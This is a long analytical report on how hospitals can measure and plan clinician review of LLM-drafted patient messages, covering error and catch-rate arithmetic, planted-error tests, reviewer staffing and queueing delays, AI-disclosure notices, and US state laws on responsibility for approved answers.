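A hospital can measure its own reviewers' catch rate with a test that uses planted errors. With a few more numbers, it can estimate how many wrong answers would still reach patients, how many hours of checking it would have to pay for and how long patients would wait. The worked examples here are illustrative because their inputs come from different countries, services and kinds of staff. A hospital can use the same method but would need its own numbers.

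### How many wrong answers remain

A hospital can also work out the effect of review by counting wrong answers instead of right ones. Let *e* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *d* the catch rate, and *f* the share of correct drafts that a reviewer makes wrong. After review, the share of wrong answers is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose an LLM writes 10,000 drafts and 10% are wrong. Reviewers catch 35% of the wrong ones, about the rate in the Baltimore–Washington test, and introduce errors into 1% of the correct ones. They fix 350 drafts, miss 650 and spoil 90, so 740 patients (7.4%) get a wrong answer. If only 2% of the drafts are wrong, the same reviewers fix 70, miss 130 and spoil 98. That leaves 228 wrong answers (about 2.3%), compared with 200 before review.

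Review breaks even when it removes as many errors as it adds, so that *ed* = (1 − *e*)*f*. Rearranged, this gives the largest share of correct drafts that reviewers can afford to spoil:

*f* = *ed* / (1 − *e*)

| Wrong drafts per 10,000 | Wrong answers after review (*d* = 35%, *f* = 1%) | Break-even *f* |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 740 | 3.9% |
| 500 | 420 | 1.8% |
| 200 | 228 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 164 | 0.4% |

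With these reviewers, checking reduces the number of errors only if more than about 2.8% of drafts are wrong. Below that rate, it may still reduce total harm. For example, at a draft error rate of 2%, reviewers add 98 errors and remove 70, so checking reduces total harm if the errors they remove are on average more than 1.4 times as harmful as those they add.

The 1% for *f* is a guess and may be too low. In a randomised trial in Kenya, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which an LLM had warned a clinician about something in the patient's notes. They rated the LLM's output as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases. Clinicians did not follow the advice at all in 232 cases. Even if those included all 82 outputs that the experts rated as neutral or unsafe, clinicians set aside good advice in at least 150 of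 the 918 cases (16%). This is a reason to measure *f* instead of assuming that it is small, but it is not an estimate of *f*, because a warning is not a draft and some of these clinicians may have treated the patient well anyway.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that, in live use in Kenyan clinics, the LLM made actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and that 67 of them appeared in the final notes. Clinicians kept out the other 48, or 42%. This is higher than 35% but probably optimistic for *d*, because someone reviewing a draft message has to act to stop an error, while these clinicians could keep a recommendation out by doing nothing. They left their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters.

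An average catch rate can also mislead. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that clinicians and AI may fail on the same ambiguous or unusual cases. It gives the example of mammography, where the lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. If patient messages are similar, reviewers will catch a smaller share of the LLM's real errors than of errors planted in easy messages.

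### When patients act before the correction

If the patient gets the draft first and the verdict later, some patients act on an unchecked answer. Let *a* be the share who do so, including anyone whom the correction never reaches. These patients face the draft's error rate, *e*, and everyone else faces the rate after review, *r*:

*ae* + (1 − *a*)*r*

If 10% of drafts are wrong, review brings this down to 7.4%, and a fifth of patients act before the review, then 7.9% of patients act on a wrong answer. Answering before review adds few errors here because the reviewers miss most of them. It would add more if the reviewers were better. If they caught 90% of errors, 1.9% of patients would act on a wrong answer when the service waited for review, and 3.5% would when it answered first.

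A hospital can estimate *a* by phoning a sample of patients whose answers a doctor corrected and asking what they had already done. It should do this separately for each topic, because an average across questions about hair washing and blood thinners would hide the risk.

### How many hours reviewers need

The staff time for review is the number of questions multiplied by the share reviewed and the average time per review. PROMPTS, the Kenyan text-message service, was receiving about 12,000 questions a day, and the cataract surgeons took 27.9 seconds per answer when they edited drafts directly. Reviewing every answer at that speed would take 93 hours a day. If a reviewer can do six hours of careful reading in a shift, the service would need 16 reviewers each day and about 22 on staff to cover weekends. Reviewing 5% of answers would take less than five hours a day, which one person could manage.

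The message volume and the editing time come from very different settings, and the time per review can change the total greatly. At New York's median of 331 seconds for a message with a draft, 12,000 messages would take about 1,100 hours.

The benefit of reviewing 5% of drafts depends on how they are chosen. Of the 10,000 drafts in the example, 1,000 are wrong. If software picks 500 at random, about 50 of them will be wrong, and review will reduce the total number of errors by only about 13. If the software selects well enough that 300 of its 500 are wrong, reviewers will fix 105 of those and spoil two correct drafts. That would still leave 897 wrong answers, but it would achieve two-fifths of the improvement from full review in a twentieth of the time. Spending on better selection may therefore help patients more than spending on more reviewers.

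The calculation also has to include unneeded drafts. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, 80% of drafts were for messages that got no reply, so there were four unneeded drafts for each reply. If a draft saves 24 seconds on every reply, the saving disappears once staff spend more than six seconds reading each unneeded draft. The real limit is probably lower, because staff in New York seem to have started only about a fifth of their replies from the draft. That brings the average saving below five seconds per reply and the limit to just over one second per unneeded draft. A hospital could avoid most of this extra reading by hiding the draft until someone presses the reply button.

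### Why delays grow before reviewers are fully busy

A reviewer who handles 120 drafts an hour checks one every 30 seconds on average. If a draft arrived exactly every 30 seconds and took exactly 30 seconds to check, nobody would wait. But several patients sometimes write at once, and some drafts take longer to check, so a queue forms. The reviewer can't work ahead in quiet moments because the next draft doesn't exist yet.

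In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and widely varying review times, the mean time from a draft's arrival to the end of its review is one hour divided by the spare capacity in drafts per hour. If clinicians can review 120 drafts an hour and 60 arrive, the spare capacity is 60 and the mean time is one minute. If 114 arrive, the spare capacity is six and the mean time is ten minutes, with one draft in 20 taking more than half an hour. The mean time is ten times as long, although arrivals have less than doubled. At 120 arrivals an hour, the queue grows without limit.

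Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the wait before a review begins:

wait = *u* / (1 − *u*) × (1 + *v*) / 2 × *t*

Here *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy, *t* is the average review time, and *v* measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). The simplest version has *v* = 1. At 114 drafts an hour, it gives a wait of 9.5 minutes before a review that averages 30 seconds. If every review took exactly 30 seconds, *v* would be zero and the wait would halve.

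Real review times can vary more than the simplest version assumes. Sharma and colleagues report that surgeons took an average of 27.9 seconds, with a standard deviation of 39.9 seconds, so *v* is about 2 and the wait at 114 drafts an hour would be about 14.5 minutes. Surgeons approved most drafts quickly, but a few took minutes and would delay every draft queued behind them. A hospital could reduce the wait by letting reviewers move slow cases to a separate list, as long as someone is responsible for clearing it.

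Errors that come back for repair make task times vary more. In an example from Bartolucci and Vivo, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, checking takes half an hour, but 15% of tasks return later with an error that takes over two hours to repair. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes. With one new task every two hours, however, the formula gives a wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without, so the longer wait cancels out the nine minutes saved on the work. In a message service, the returning task might be a patient who phones because the answer made no sense or left out her medicine.

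The delay and the catch rate also affect each other. In Bartolucci and Vivo's theory, a busy reviewer has reason to check less, because each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. In one of their examples, when risky drafts become more common, the reviewer goes from checking drafts with at least an 11% suspected chance of error to checking only those with at least a 33% chance. They did not test this on real reviewers, but it is plausible enough that a hospital should measure its catch rate during the busiest hour of the week as well as at quiet times.

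### Planning for several reviewers and busy days

With several reviewers, the load is the number of drafts that need review each hour divided by the number the whole team can review in an hour. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) makes the same calculation for software that passes its uncertain cases to people. If 12,000 questions arrived evenly over 12 hours and each took 27.9 seconds to review, eight reviewers working without breaks would be busy 97% of the time. A ninth would lower this to 86%. The added spare time keeps the queue short, though the extra reviewer may look idle for part of the day.

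Questions also arrive when nobody is on duty. Suppose a service sends 600 drafts a day for review, evenly around the clock, and one reviewer works from 8 am to 8 pm. When she arrives, 300 drafts are waiting, and she needs almost three hours to clear them while new ones come in. The simple formula leaves out this backlog and gives a mean delay of about 35 seconds. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), a theoretical study of content moderation, accounts for such gaps by letting the number of available reviewers change over time. A hospital can do much the same in a spreadsheet with one row for each hour of the week.

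On some days, more answers will need review than any plan allows for. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes limiting the review queue to what the reviewers can handle and sending the rest down a separate path. This protects reviewers from having to rush, but if software released the surplus answers unread, some patients would lose the safeguard of clinician review on the busiest days. It would be safer to send those patients a prepared message that says when to expect an answer and whom to call if the matter is urgent.

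Software can also take the length of the queue into account when it decides which answers to send for review. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) gives a mathematical version in which the decision also depends on how consistently the LLM answers the same question. But it assumes the experts are always right. If reviewers catch only 35% of errors, each review is much less useful than the calculation implies, and the software would send them too many answers.

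### Why CataractBot's patients waited 160 minutes

CataractBot's reviewers had enough capacity. They received 1,797 answers in 24 weeks, or about 11 a day, which at 28 seconds each is about five minutes of work a day. By Little's law, the average number of items waiting in a queue equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average delay. With 11 answers a day and a delay of 160 minutes, about one answer was waiting on average.

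That answer was delayed because the surgeons were operating, seeing patients or asleep. Once a reviewer looked and tapped "No", the correction came an average of 1.6 minutes later, according to Sachdeva and colleagues, so faster software or a better editing screen would hardly have shortened the patient's wait.

Fixed review times would make the delay predictable. Suppose questions arrive evenly between 8 am and 8 pm, and a surgeon reviews all waiting answers at 8 am, noon and 4 pm. Questions sent before 4 pm wait two hours on average. Those sent later wait until the next morning, 14 hours on average, so the overall mean is six hours. A fourth session at 8 pm would cut the mean to two hours and the longest wait to four. The surgeon would review the same number of answers, but in four sessions a day instead of three.

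CataractBot's timetable made questions late in the day more likely. On five days around the operation, it reminded patients and their relatives at 4 pm that they could ask questions, and questions peaked between 3 pm and 6 pm. Reviewers also received the day's last list of overdue questions at 4 pm. Sending the reminder to patients in the morning might have shortened some waits at no cost.

A duty rota can shorten the delay more than fixed sessions can. If four surgeons each cover three hours of the day, each will get about three questions per shift, and a phone alert could bring the average delay down to 10 or 15 minutes. However, the surgeon on duty may not know the patient, and so could miss more of the advice that is wrong only for that patient. As a compromise, the hospital could give the patient's own surgeon 30 minutes to respond, instead of CataractBot's three hours, and then pass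 the question to the surgeon on duty.

### Measuring delay and staff time

A hospital should report the median and 95th percentile of the delay until a verified answer reaches the patient. Only one patient in 20 waits longer than the 95th percentile. The hospital should count answers that nobody verified as still waiting. Reviewers gave no verdict on 131 of CataractBot's 1,797 answers, or 7.3%. Because this is more than 5%, CataractBot's 95th percentile delay can't be given in hours.

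To measure staff time, the software should record every period in which a reviewer has a draft open, whether or not the reviewer sends anything. The total should include time spent on corrections, updates to the knowledge base and calls from patients who did not understand an answer. A sensible rule for drafts left open during breaks is to stop the clock after two minutes without a click or keystroke. Watching a few reviewers at work can show whether this rule excludes time they spend thinking.

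If the hospital gives drafts to a random half of the reviewers in the first month and to the rest later, it can compare these times with and without drafts. Hu and colleagues found that studies of AI-drafted replies differ widely in what they measure and how, so the hospital should write down its definitions before it sees any results.

### Using second ratings to find *e* and *f*

To measure *e* and *f*, a hospital needs to keep the original draft and the message the patient received. Two clinicians who had no part in the review then rate a random sample of both, without knowing which is which. *e* is the share of drafts they rate as wrong, and *f* is the share of correct drafts that became wrong by the time they were sent.

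The raters should not see the first reviewer's decision. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) gives similar advice about software that judges clinical answers. It cites a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. A colleague's approval could influence a rater in the same way.

Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If the raters find eight wrong drafts among 400, the estimate of *e* is 2%, with a standard 95% interval from 1.0% to 3.9%. If reviewers spoiled four of roughly 400 correct drafts, the estimate of *f* is 1%, with an interval from 0.4% to 2.5%. The break-even value for *f* is then 0.7%, which is inside that interval, so the hospital could not tell whether review was reducing errors or adding them. Finding out would take about 4,000 messages. A reviewer can spoil a draft only by changing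 it, so if reviewers edit a quarter of the drafts, the raters need to read only about 1,000 pairs to estimate *f*.

Raters will also disagree about what counts as harmful. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), ten people with clinical backgrounds judged the same 50 errors made by AI systems in hospital cases. Their agreement on whether an error could cause moderate or severe harm was not far above chance, with a kappa of 0.16. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* also reports poor agreement between the physicians who rated drafts. In the main part of Chen, Jiang and colleagues' study, three raters judged each decision independently, and senior physicians settled the widest disagreements. A hospital could use two raters and have a third clinician settle such disagreements.

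An LLM rater would be cheaper, but in the same study an LLM judged 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% by the physicians' standard. A hospital that used the LLM's figure for *e* would overstate the errors that review could remove.

The study also gives a reason to rate the whole message, not just the sentence the reviewer corrected. When an AI system received a correction that included the right action and the reason for it, it fixed the original error 73.6% of the time, but in 30.2% of cases it made a new potentially unsafe decision soon afterwards. The AI made these decisions over the course of a hospital stay, so the rate for short messages may be quite different. Still, a draft should count as caught only if the final message to the patient is right.

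### Planting errors that test the reviewer fairly

The hospital can also estimate the catch rate from second ratings, but slowly. If 2% of drafts are wrong, a sample of 400 contains only about eight errors for reviewers to catch. By planting errors in drafts, the hospital can test reviewers on as many as it needs.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a procedure for testing judgement of AI output in science that would suit patient messages. The tester first works out the right answer independently and keeps a verified copy. She then introduces one error into each draft, so she knows which error a correction fixed. She also records how long the reviewer takes and what information the reviewer can see.

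A hospital should use a planted error only if two clinicians both consider it important. Otherwise, a reviewer who sensibly leaves a trivial flaw alone will appear to have missed something. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), 12 clinical reviewers examined 117 medical answers into which an LLM had inserted errors, with two reviewers for each answer. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment, and the two reviewers agreed on 69% of the answers. They agreed strongly about wrong doses and thresholds but less about exaggerated confidence or excessive urgency.

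The error should not be too obvious either. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in research papers, but the first set was too basic to be a useful test because the AI caught the errors so easily. The harder version included deletions, such as removing a sentence on how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The equivalent in a patient message would be deleting the sentence that tells the patient to come in today.

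Catch rates can vary greatly between types of error. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, physicists checking radiotherapy plans caught 25% of errors that made the dose too high or too low, and 75% when they had a checklist. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids in hospital, 55% of participants noticed a documented allergy and 63% an expired drug. The mix of planted errors should therefore resemble the mix of real errors the LLM makes. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of wrong doses and 20% of missing warnings. A test with equal numbers of each would give a catch rate of 40%, but if nine in ten real errors are missing warnings, reviewers would catch only 24% of real errors.

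A useful test could take each of ten reviewers about an hour and a half. Each would read 200 drafts, ten of them with a planted error, at 28 seconds a draft. The hospital should split the reading into several sessions. Together, the reviewers would have 100 chances to catch an error. If they catch 35, the interval for *d* runs from about 26% to 45%. In the example with 10% of drafts wrong, the remaining error rate would then be between 6.4% and 8.3%.

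### Keeping planted errors away from patients

The first test should run outside the live record system. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* describes an isolated platform for testing AI tools on portal messages, so that a fault cannot affect patients or their records. However, reviewers know they are in a test and may read more carefully than usual.

If the hospital later adds planted errors to the live queue, it should attach them to invented patients with no working phone number or portal account, so that the software cannot deliver a test message even if it fails to recognise it as a test. The sending software should also block every message marked as a test. Staff should try both safeguards with a harmless message before they plant any errors. Nobody should plant an error in a draft for a real patient in the live queue. To test whether doctors notice advice that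 is wrong for a patient they know, the hospital can use copies of old messages on the isolated platform.

A planted error can also reach patients indirectly if the service reuses approved answers, as CataractBot does. If a doctor approved the error, it could be sent to real patients the next day. The software must keep test messages out of the knowledge base, the store of reusable answers, and any data used to train the LLM.

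The reviewer should learn that a message was a test as soon as she approves or corrects it, before she phones anyone, books an appointment or calls an ambulance. The tests should pause when the queue is long, because each one delays a real patient. At the end of each day, someone should check that the number of test messages stopped equals the number planted.

Staff also need to know in advance how the hospital will use the results. If managers use missed errors to discipline individuals, reviewers may protect themselves by rewriting everything, which would take longer and could introduce errors into more drafts that were correct. Reporting the results by team and type of error would give the hospital the figures it needs for the calculation.

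### A test plan and when to stop

The limits in this plan are suggestions, because no study has established the right ones. A hospital should set its own limits before it sees any results, and name a clinician who can switch off the drafts without asking permission.

| Stage | What to do | When to stop or change course |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Old questions, two weeks | Have the LLM answer 400 past questions. Two clinicians rate each draft to find *e* for each topic. | A draft could cause severe harm: exclude that topic until the cause is fixed. |
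| 2. Isolated test, two weeks | Ten reviewers read 200 drafts each, with ten planted errors per reviewer. Find *d* for each type of error and the time per draft. | Reviewers miss more than half of the planted emergencies: send prepared emergency texts in place of drafts. |
| 3. Live use with review before release, eight weeks | Give drafts to a random half of the reviewers. Log all staff time and every delay for both halves. | After four weeks, drafts take more time and the answers are no better: switch them off. The 95th percentile exceeds the limit for a topic on three days in a week: add reviewers or take fewer questions. |
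| 4. Second ratings, during stage 3 | Two clinicians compare drafts with sent messages to find *f*. | *f* is above *ed* / (1 − *e*) for dangerous errors: change the review screen or who reviews, then repeat stage 2. |
| 5. Routine use | Plant a few errors each week and rate a random sample of answers, including any that nobody reviewed. Repeat stages 1 and 2 whenever the LLM or its instructions change. | A planted error reaches a patient: stop planting at once. An approved answer seriously harms a patient: stop drafting on that topic and investigate. |

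A reasonable limit on delay might be two hours for a question about medicines on the day before surgery and a day for one about hair washing.

A service can switch off the drafts only if its staff can answer the questions without them. At the surgeons' 52 seconds per written answer, this would take about ten minutes a day for a service like CataractBot, with 11 questions a day. For a helpline with 12,000 questions a day, it would take 173 hours of staff time every day. A helpline that has planned for five hours of review cannot find the extra staff at short notice, so before launch it needs a way to switch off one topic at a time and a prepared message for the patients affected.

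## What approval means to patients and in law

A hospital that runs these tests will know how many errors its reviewers catch, but its patients will see only a sign of approval. CataractBot's patients see a green tick, and portal patients usually see a clinician's name at the end of the message. In some places, approval also changes which legal rules apply.

### What a patient can learn from a green tick

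A patient who sees the tick can conclude that someone at the hospital accepted the answer. She can't tell whether the surgeon spent five seconds or five minutes on it, whether he had her record open, or whether he or an LLM wrote the sentences. If he corrected the draft, she can't know that he never saw the final wording.

A patient also has few ways to check the answer herself. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (Du, Paluch and colleagues, 2024) describes one patient who asked GPT-4 about persistent neck pain while a doctor watched. GPT-4 suggested ibuprofen, which seemed right to the patient until the doctor objected to constant use of painkillers. Nobody established whether GPT-4 or the doctor was right about the drug, and a single case can't show how often this happens. But the patient had not thought of the objection and accepted it because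 a doctor gave a reason.

Du and colleagues argue that patients can reasonably rely on a doctor's advice even when they cannot assess it, because doctors have a licence, professional duties and a complaints body. A clinician's tick on an AI answer can lead patients to trust it in the same way, but that trust is justified only if the clinician really considered the answer.

Since January 2026, California's AB 489 has prohibited words or design elements implying that an AI system holds a healthcare licence, according to the law firm Akerman. It also bars AI features that suggest a licensed person is providing the care when none is. A tick shown after a doctor approves an answer should comply with the law, but the same tick would be harder to defend on an old answer that software matched to a new patient's question.

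### How patients react when they learn that AI wrote the reply

In late 2023, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues tested disclosure on 1,455 members of a patient advisory panel at Duke University's health system (*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, 2025). Each member was to read three imagined exchanges, about a medication refill, a side effect and a scan that might show cancer. Either physicians or GPT-3.5 had written each reply. The researchers randomly labelled the replies as human-written, AI-written or not at all, so some labels were false.

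| Comparison | Difference in satisfaction, on a 5-point scale (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| AI's text over physicians' text | 0.30 (0.23 to 0.37) |
| Human label over AI label | 0.13 (0.05 to 0.22) |
| No label over AI label | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.17) |

The AI's replies were longer and more detailed, and respondents also felt more cared for when reading them, by 0.43 points. The label mattered much less. Respondents were satisfied in 78% of ratings with an AI label, 81% with no label and 82% with a human label. The label's effect did not vary reliably with who wrote the text or how serious the topic was. If the effects of authorship and labelling simply add up, a reply written by AI and labelled as such would still score about 0.2 points higher than an unlabelled reply from a physician.

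A hospital therefore risks only a small loss of satisfaction by telling patients about the AI, though the respondents were volunteers, most had degrees, and none was waiting for a real answer. No reply in the experiment was labelled as drafted by AI and checked by a doctor, which is the case that matters most for clinician review. Satisfaction is also a limited measure, and the researchers did not ask whether a label made people more likely to question a doubtful answer.

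In a follow-up survey, 893 of the respondents ranked five ways of disclosing the AI's part. The most popular, ranked first by a third of them, named Dr. T. as the writer, helped by "automated tools". That wording may reassure patients, but it is untrue if Dr. T. only approved the text, as the cataract surgeons usually did.

Respondents rated unlabelled replies much like those labelled as human, so Cavalier and colleagues suspect that patients assume a person wrote the message unless told otherwise. A Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026 supports this. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that 16% said their healthcare providers had ever used AI in their care, 37% thought they had not and 46% did not know. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey, 81% of physicians said they used AI in their practices. The two figures measure different things, since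 a physician may use AI only for paperwork or for other patients, but the wide gap suggests that many patients don't know when their providers use AI in their care.

### California's exemption for messages that someone has read

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) applies to hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. These messages must include a notice that AI generated them and clear instructions for reaching a person. In an email the notice goes at the beginning, and in an online chat it must stay on display throughout. The requirements do not apply to messages that a clinician has reviewed, or to messages about appointments or bills.

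A message that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" also needs no notice. The legislature added this exemption by amendment, according to the Medical Board of California (2024), which can discipline physicians who break the law. The statute does not define the phrase. It sets no minimum review time and does not require the provider to open the patient's record or the hospital to keep proof of the review. It also does not state when the review must take place, though the law firm Morgan Lewis (2024) interprets it as before the message is sent. That seems the only sensible reading, since otherwise the patient would receive an unchecked answer with no notice.

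None of the services below runs in California, but if the statute's wording were applied to them, the result would depend heavily on the details of how clinicians review the answers.

| What the patient receives | Would AB 3030 require a notice? |
|---|---|
| A draft about symptoms that a doctor read before it went out | No |
| A draft sent at once for a doctor to check later | Yes |
| A medical answer approved only by a coordinator without a licence | Yes |
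| A doctor's correction that an LLM merged into the draft and the doctor did not reread | Probably |
| An answer that a doctor approved for an earlier patient | Unclear |
| The time of an appointment | No |

### Other rules that depend on a licensed professional

A second California law, AB 1979, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires hospitals and clinics to take reasonable steps so that licensed providers can still use their own judgement when AI informs a patient's care (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979*, 2026). Hospitals and clinics also may not let AI independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a licence, or let it direct unlicensed staff in performing one.

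This could limit selective review, in which some answers are sent without a clinician reading them. The law exempts communication that involves no professional judgement, such as reminders or helping patients find information. The exemption probably covers sending the hospital's standard leaflet on washing after surgery, but not telling a particular patient to stop her blood thinner, however high the model's confidence. A hospital would need legal advice on the many questions that fall between these examples.

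Elsewhere in the US, the rules give review different effects:

- In Illinois, AI may recommend a plan for therapy only if a licensed provider signs off on it, and Texas requires doctors to review AI-generated patient records personally, according to PYMNTS. Texas practitioners have also had to disclose AI use to patients since January 2026, as JD Supra's *New Year, New AI Rules* explains.
- Six states had laws by August 2025 under which a physician or other qualified professional must make the final review before an insurer rejects a claim, according to Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025).
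- Maine bars mental health professionals from using AI for therapeutic communication at all, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), so a therapist's approval would presumably not make an AI-drafted message lawful there. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Maine with Colorado, Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

Approval does not always satisfy regulators either. In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing AI that helps renew prescriptions, and a licensed practitioner authorises every request. In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board still recommended suspending the programme, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) describes the dispute and reports 33 new state laws on health AI by the end of July, so a service that works across state lines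 is likely to face different rules in each state.

### Whether the exemption rewards a quick approval

Avoiding AB 3030's notice is a poor reason to start reviewing messages. Software can add a notice to every message at almost no cost. Reading 1,000 messages would take a clinician nearly six hours at 21 seconds each, the time cataract surgeons spent on drafts they left unchanged.

Once a hospital has decided to review drafts, it has an incentive to do so quickly, because a careful check and a hasty one both remove the notice, and the careful one takes longer. A hospital could not honestly claim the exemption if the doctor approved a draft too quickly to have read it. At four words a second, a 60-word draft takes 15 seconds to read, so a logged approval after two seconds would be hard to explain. But a doctor who reads the draft once, without opening the chart or thinking about what the draft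 omits, appears to meet the statute's wording in full.

The patient then loses the notice, although review makes the answers only modestly safer. In the earlier example, review reduced the share of wrong answers from 10% to 7.4%, yet the reviewed answers might reach patients without a warning or a contact number.

A better rule would keep the contact instructions on every AI-drafted message and require the notice to state whether a clinician had reviewed it. Duke's results suggest that patients would mind this only slightly. Patients might stop reading a notice that appears on every AI-drafted message, but they would not have to infer from a missing notice that someone had checked the answer.

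The risk of malpractice claims and professional discipline also gives doctors a reason to read carefully, regardless of the incentives AB 3030 creates. But these mainly apply after a patient has been harmed and someone has traced the harm to the message, so most wrong answers about something like hair washing will never lead to a complaint.

### Who should answer for an approved mistake

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the bodies that license and discipline US physicians. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) holds physicians "ultimately responsible" when they use AI, and accountable if it harms a patient. Under the policy, physicians who follow an AI's recommendation should be ready to explain why, and those who follow it without applying any judgement violate their professional duties.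 Physicians should also tell patients when and how they use AI. The policy makes no exception for text they have reviewed, so a message exempt from California's notice may still fall short of the FSMB's standard.

State boards use the policy as guidance, though it is not itself law. The New Mexico Medical Board (2025), for example, holds its licensees responsible for the care they provide with AI and expects them to be open with patients about using it.

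There are good reasons to hold the reviewer responsible. She can refuse to send the draft, and neither a patient nor a medical board can hold the LLM to account. If she bore no responsibility, she would have less reason to read closely, and if a patient were harmed, the hospital, the software company and the doctor might all blame one another. Patients also take her name on the message as a promise that she stands behind the advice.

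Putting a physician's name at the end of a message doesn't give her the means to check it. Ashoo divides the review of an AI's answer into three steps, checking whether the sources exist and contain what the AI attributes to them, whether the AI interpreted them correctly, and whether the conclusion follows and suits this patient. The first step is straightforward, but the third can require the physician to rebuild the whole argument, in which case the AI has saved her little work. The doctor in Du and colleagues' case also found that checking GPT-4 took more effort than making a diagnosis without it, though nobody timed this.

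The hospital chooses the model, how many drafts a clinician must review in an hour, and what appears beside each draft. All but one of the physicians in the Baltimore–Washington test missed a planted error, so a few careless individuals were unlikely to be the cause. Disciplining one reviewer would not change the display or workload for the next.

The FSMB's policy partly reflects this. It recommends that hospitals train physicians on their AI tools, give them reports on the tools' performance and review the tools regularly. But medical boards regulate physicians, so a board can discipline a doctor for approving a bad draft but not the manager who gave her too many to check properly. The policy may even make approval the easier choice, because a physician who departs from the AI's recommendation "should document the rationale", while one who follows it need only be prepared to provide one.

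California came close to shifting some responsibility to hospitals and developers. AB 2575 would have stopped them from avoiding liability by arguing that a clinician's failure to override the AI broke the causal link between their system and the harm, according to an April analysis by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). As amended, the bill would also have prohibited employers from punishing a worker solely for overriding the AI or relying on it. Workers would still have had to meet the usual standard of care, according to a May analysis by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026).

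Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026, the day he signed AB 1979. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that he objected because the bill would have required the state's Labor Commissioner to decide questions about clinical standards. His message did not discuss the liability provision. California hospitals will therefore have a duty to preserve a doctor's judgement, but the vetoed bill's protections for a doctor whose judgement goes against the hospital's software did not become law.

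The stronger position is that responsibility should depend on what each party could have done to prevent the error. Suppose a draft recommends a painkiller that is dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys. If the review screen showed the patient's kidney function and the doctor had time to read it, the doctor should be held responsible for the mistake. If the hospital left kidney function off the screen and allowed 20 seconds per draft, the hospital should bear most of the responsibility. The doctor should still bear some if the hospital really lets her decline to approve answers she can't check. This argument is about fairness and preventing future errors, and courts and boards may divide the blame differently.

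From January 2027, another California law, SB 503, will require developers of clinical decision support systems to give hospitals documents on how they evaluated a system, its limitations and how to monitor it. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* notes that developers have generally been unwilling to provide this information. Hospitals that receive it should tell their reviewers about the system's known weaknesses.

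### What to tell patients, what to log and how to correct an approved answer

An honest notice could read, "An AI system drafted this reply. Dr. Shah read it and checked your current medicines." The software should mention the medicines check only when the log records that Dr. Shah opened the medicines list. A reused answer needs different wording, such as "A doctor approved this answer for another patient with a similar question." Every message should also explain how to reach a person. The hospital should monitor how long reviews take, but there is little point in telling patients, because 20 seconds may be plenty for a question about shampoo and far too short for one about blood thinners.

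For each answer, the hospital should keep the draft, the final text, the reviewer's name and role, and the times she opened and approved the draft. It should also record the version of the model and its instructions, the passages the model retrieved, which parts of the patient's record were on the screen, and how many other drafts were waiting. The last two items matter in a dispute because without them the log shows only that the doctor tapped "Yes". The Texas Medical Liability Trust, an insurer, also advises physicians to set policies on audit trails and to document the AI's role in clinical decisions, according to TAFP's *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use*.

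Correcting an approved answer is harder than correcting an unverified one, because the hospital has already told the patient she can rely on it. A new message that only gives different advice would leave her with two approved answers. The correction should quote the old advice, say it was wrong, and tell her what to do now, including what to do if she has already followed it. If the error concerns a medicine or an urgent symptom, a clinician should phone her. The software should remove the approval tick from the old message where the platform allows it, since she may scroll back to it later.

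The hospital then has to find everyone else who received the same answer. This is simple if each message is stored with the knowledge base entry it came from. Otherwise, someone has to search by wording, which is slow. Staff should remove the entry before they contact anyone, so that the bot does not send the old advice to new patients. A second clinician should read the correction before it goes out, to reduce the risk of the hospital approving another mistake.
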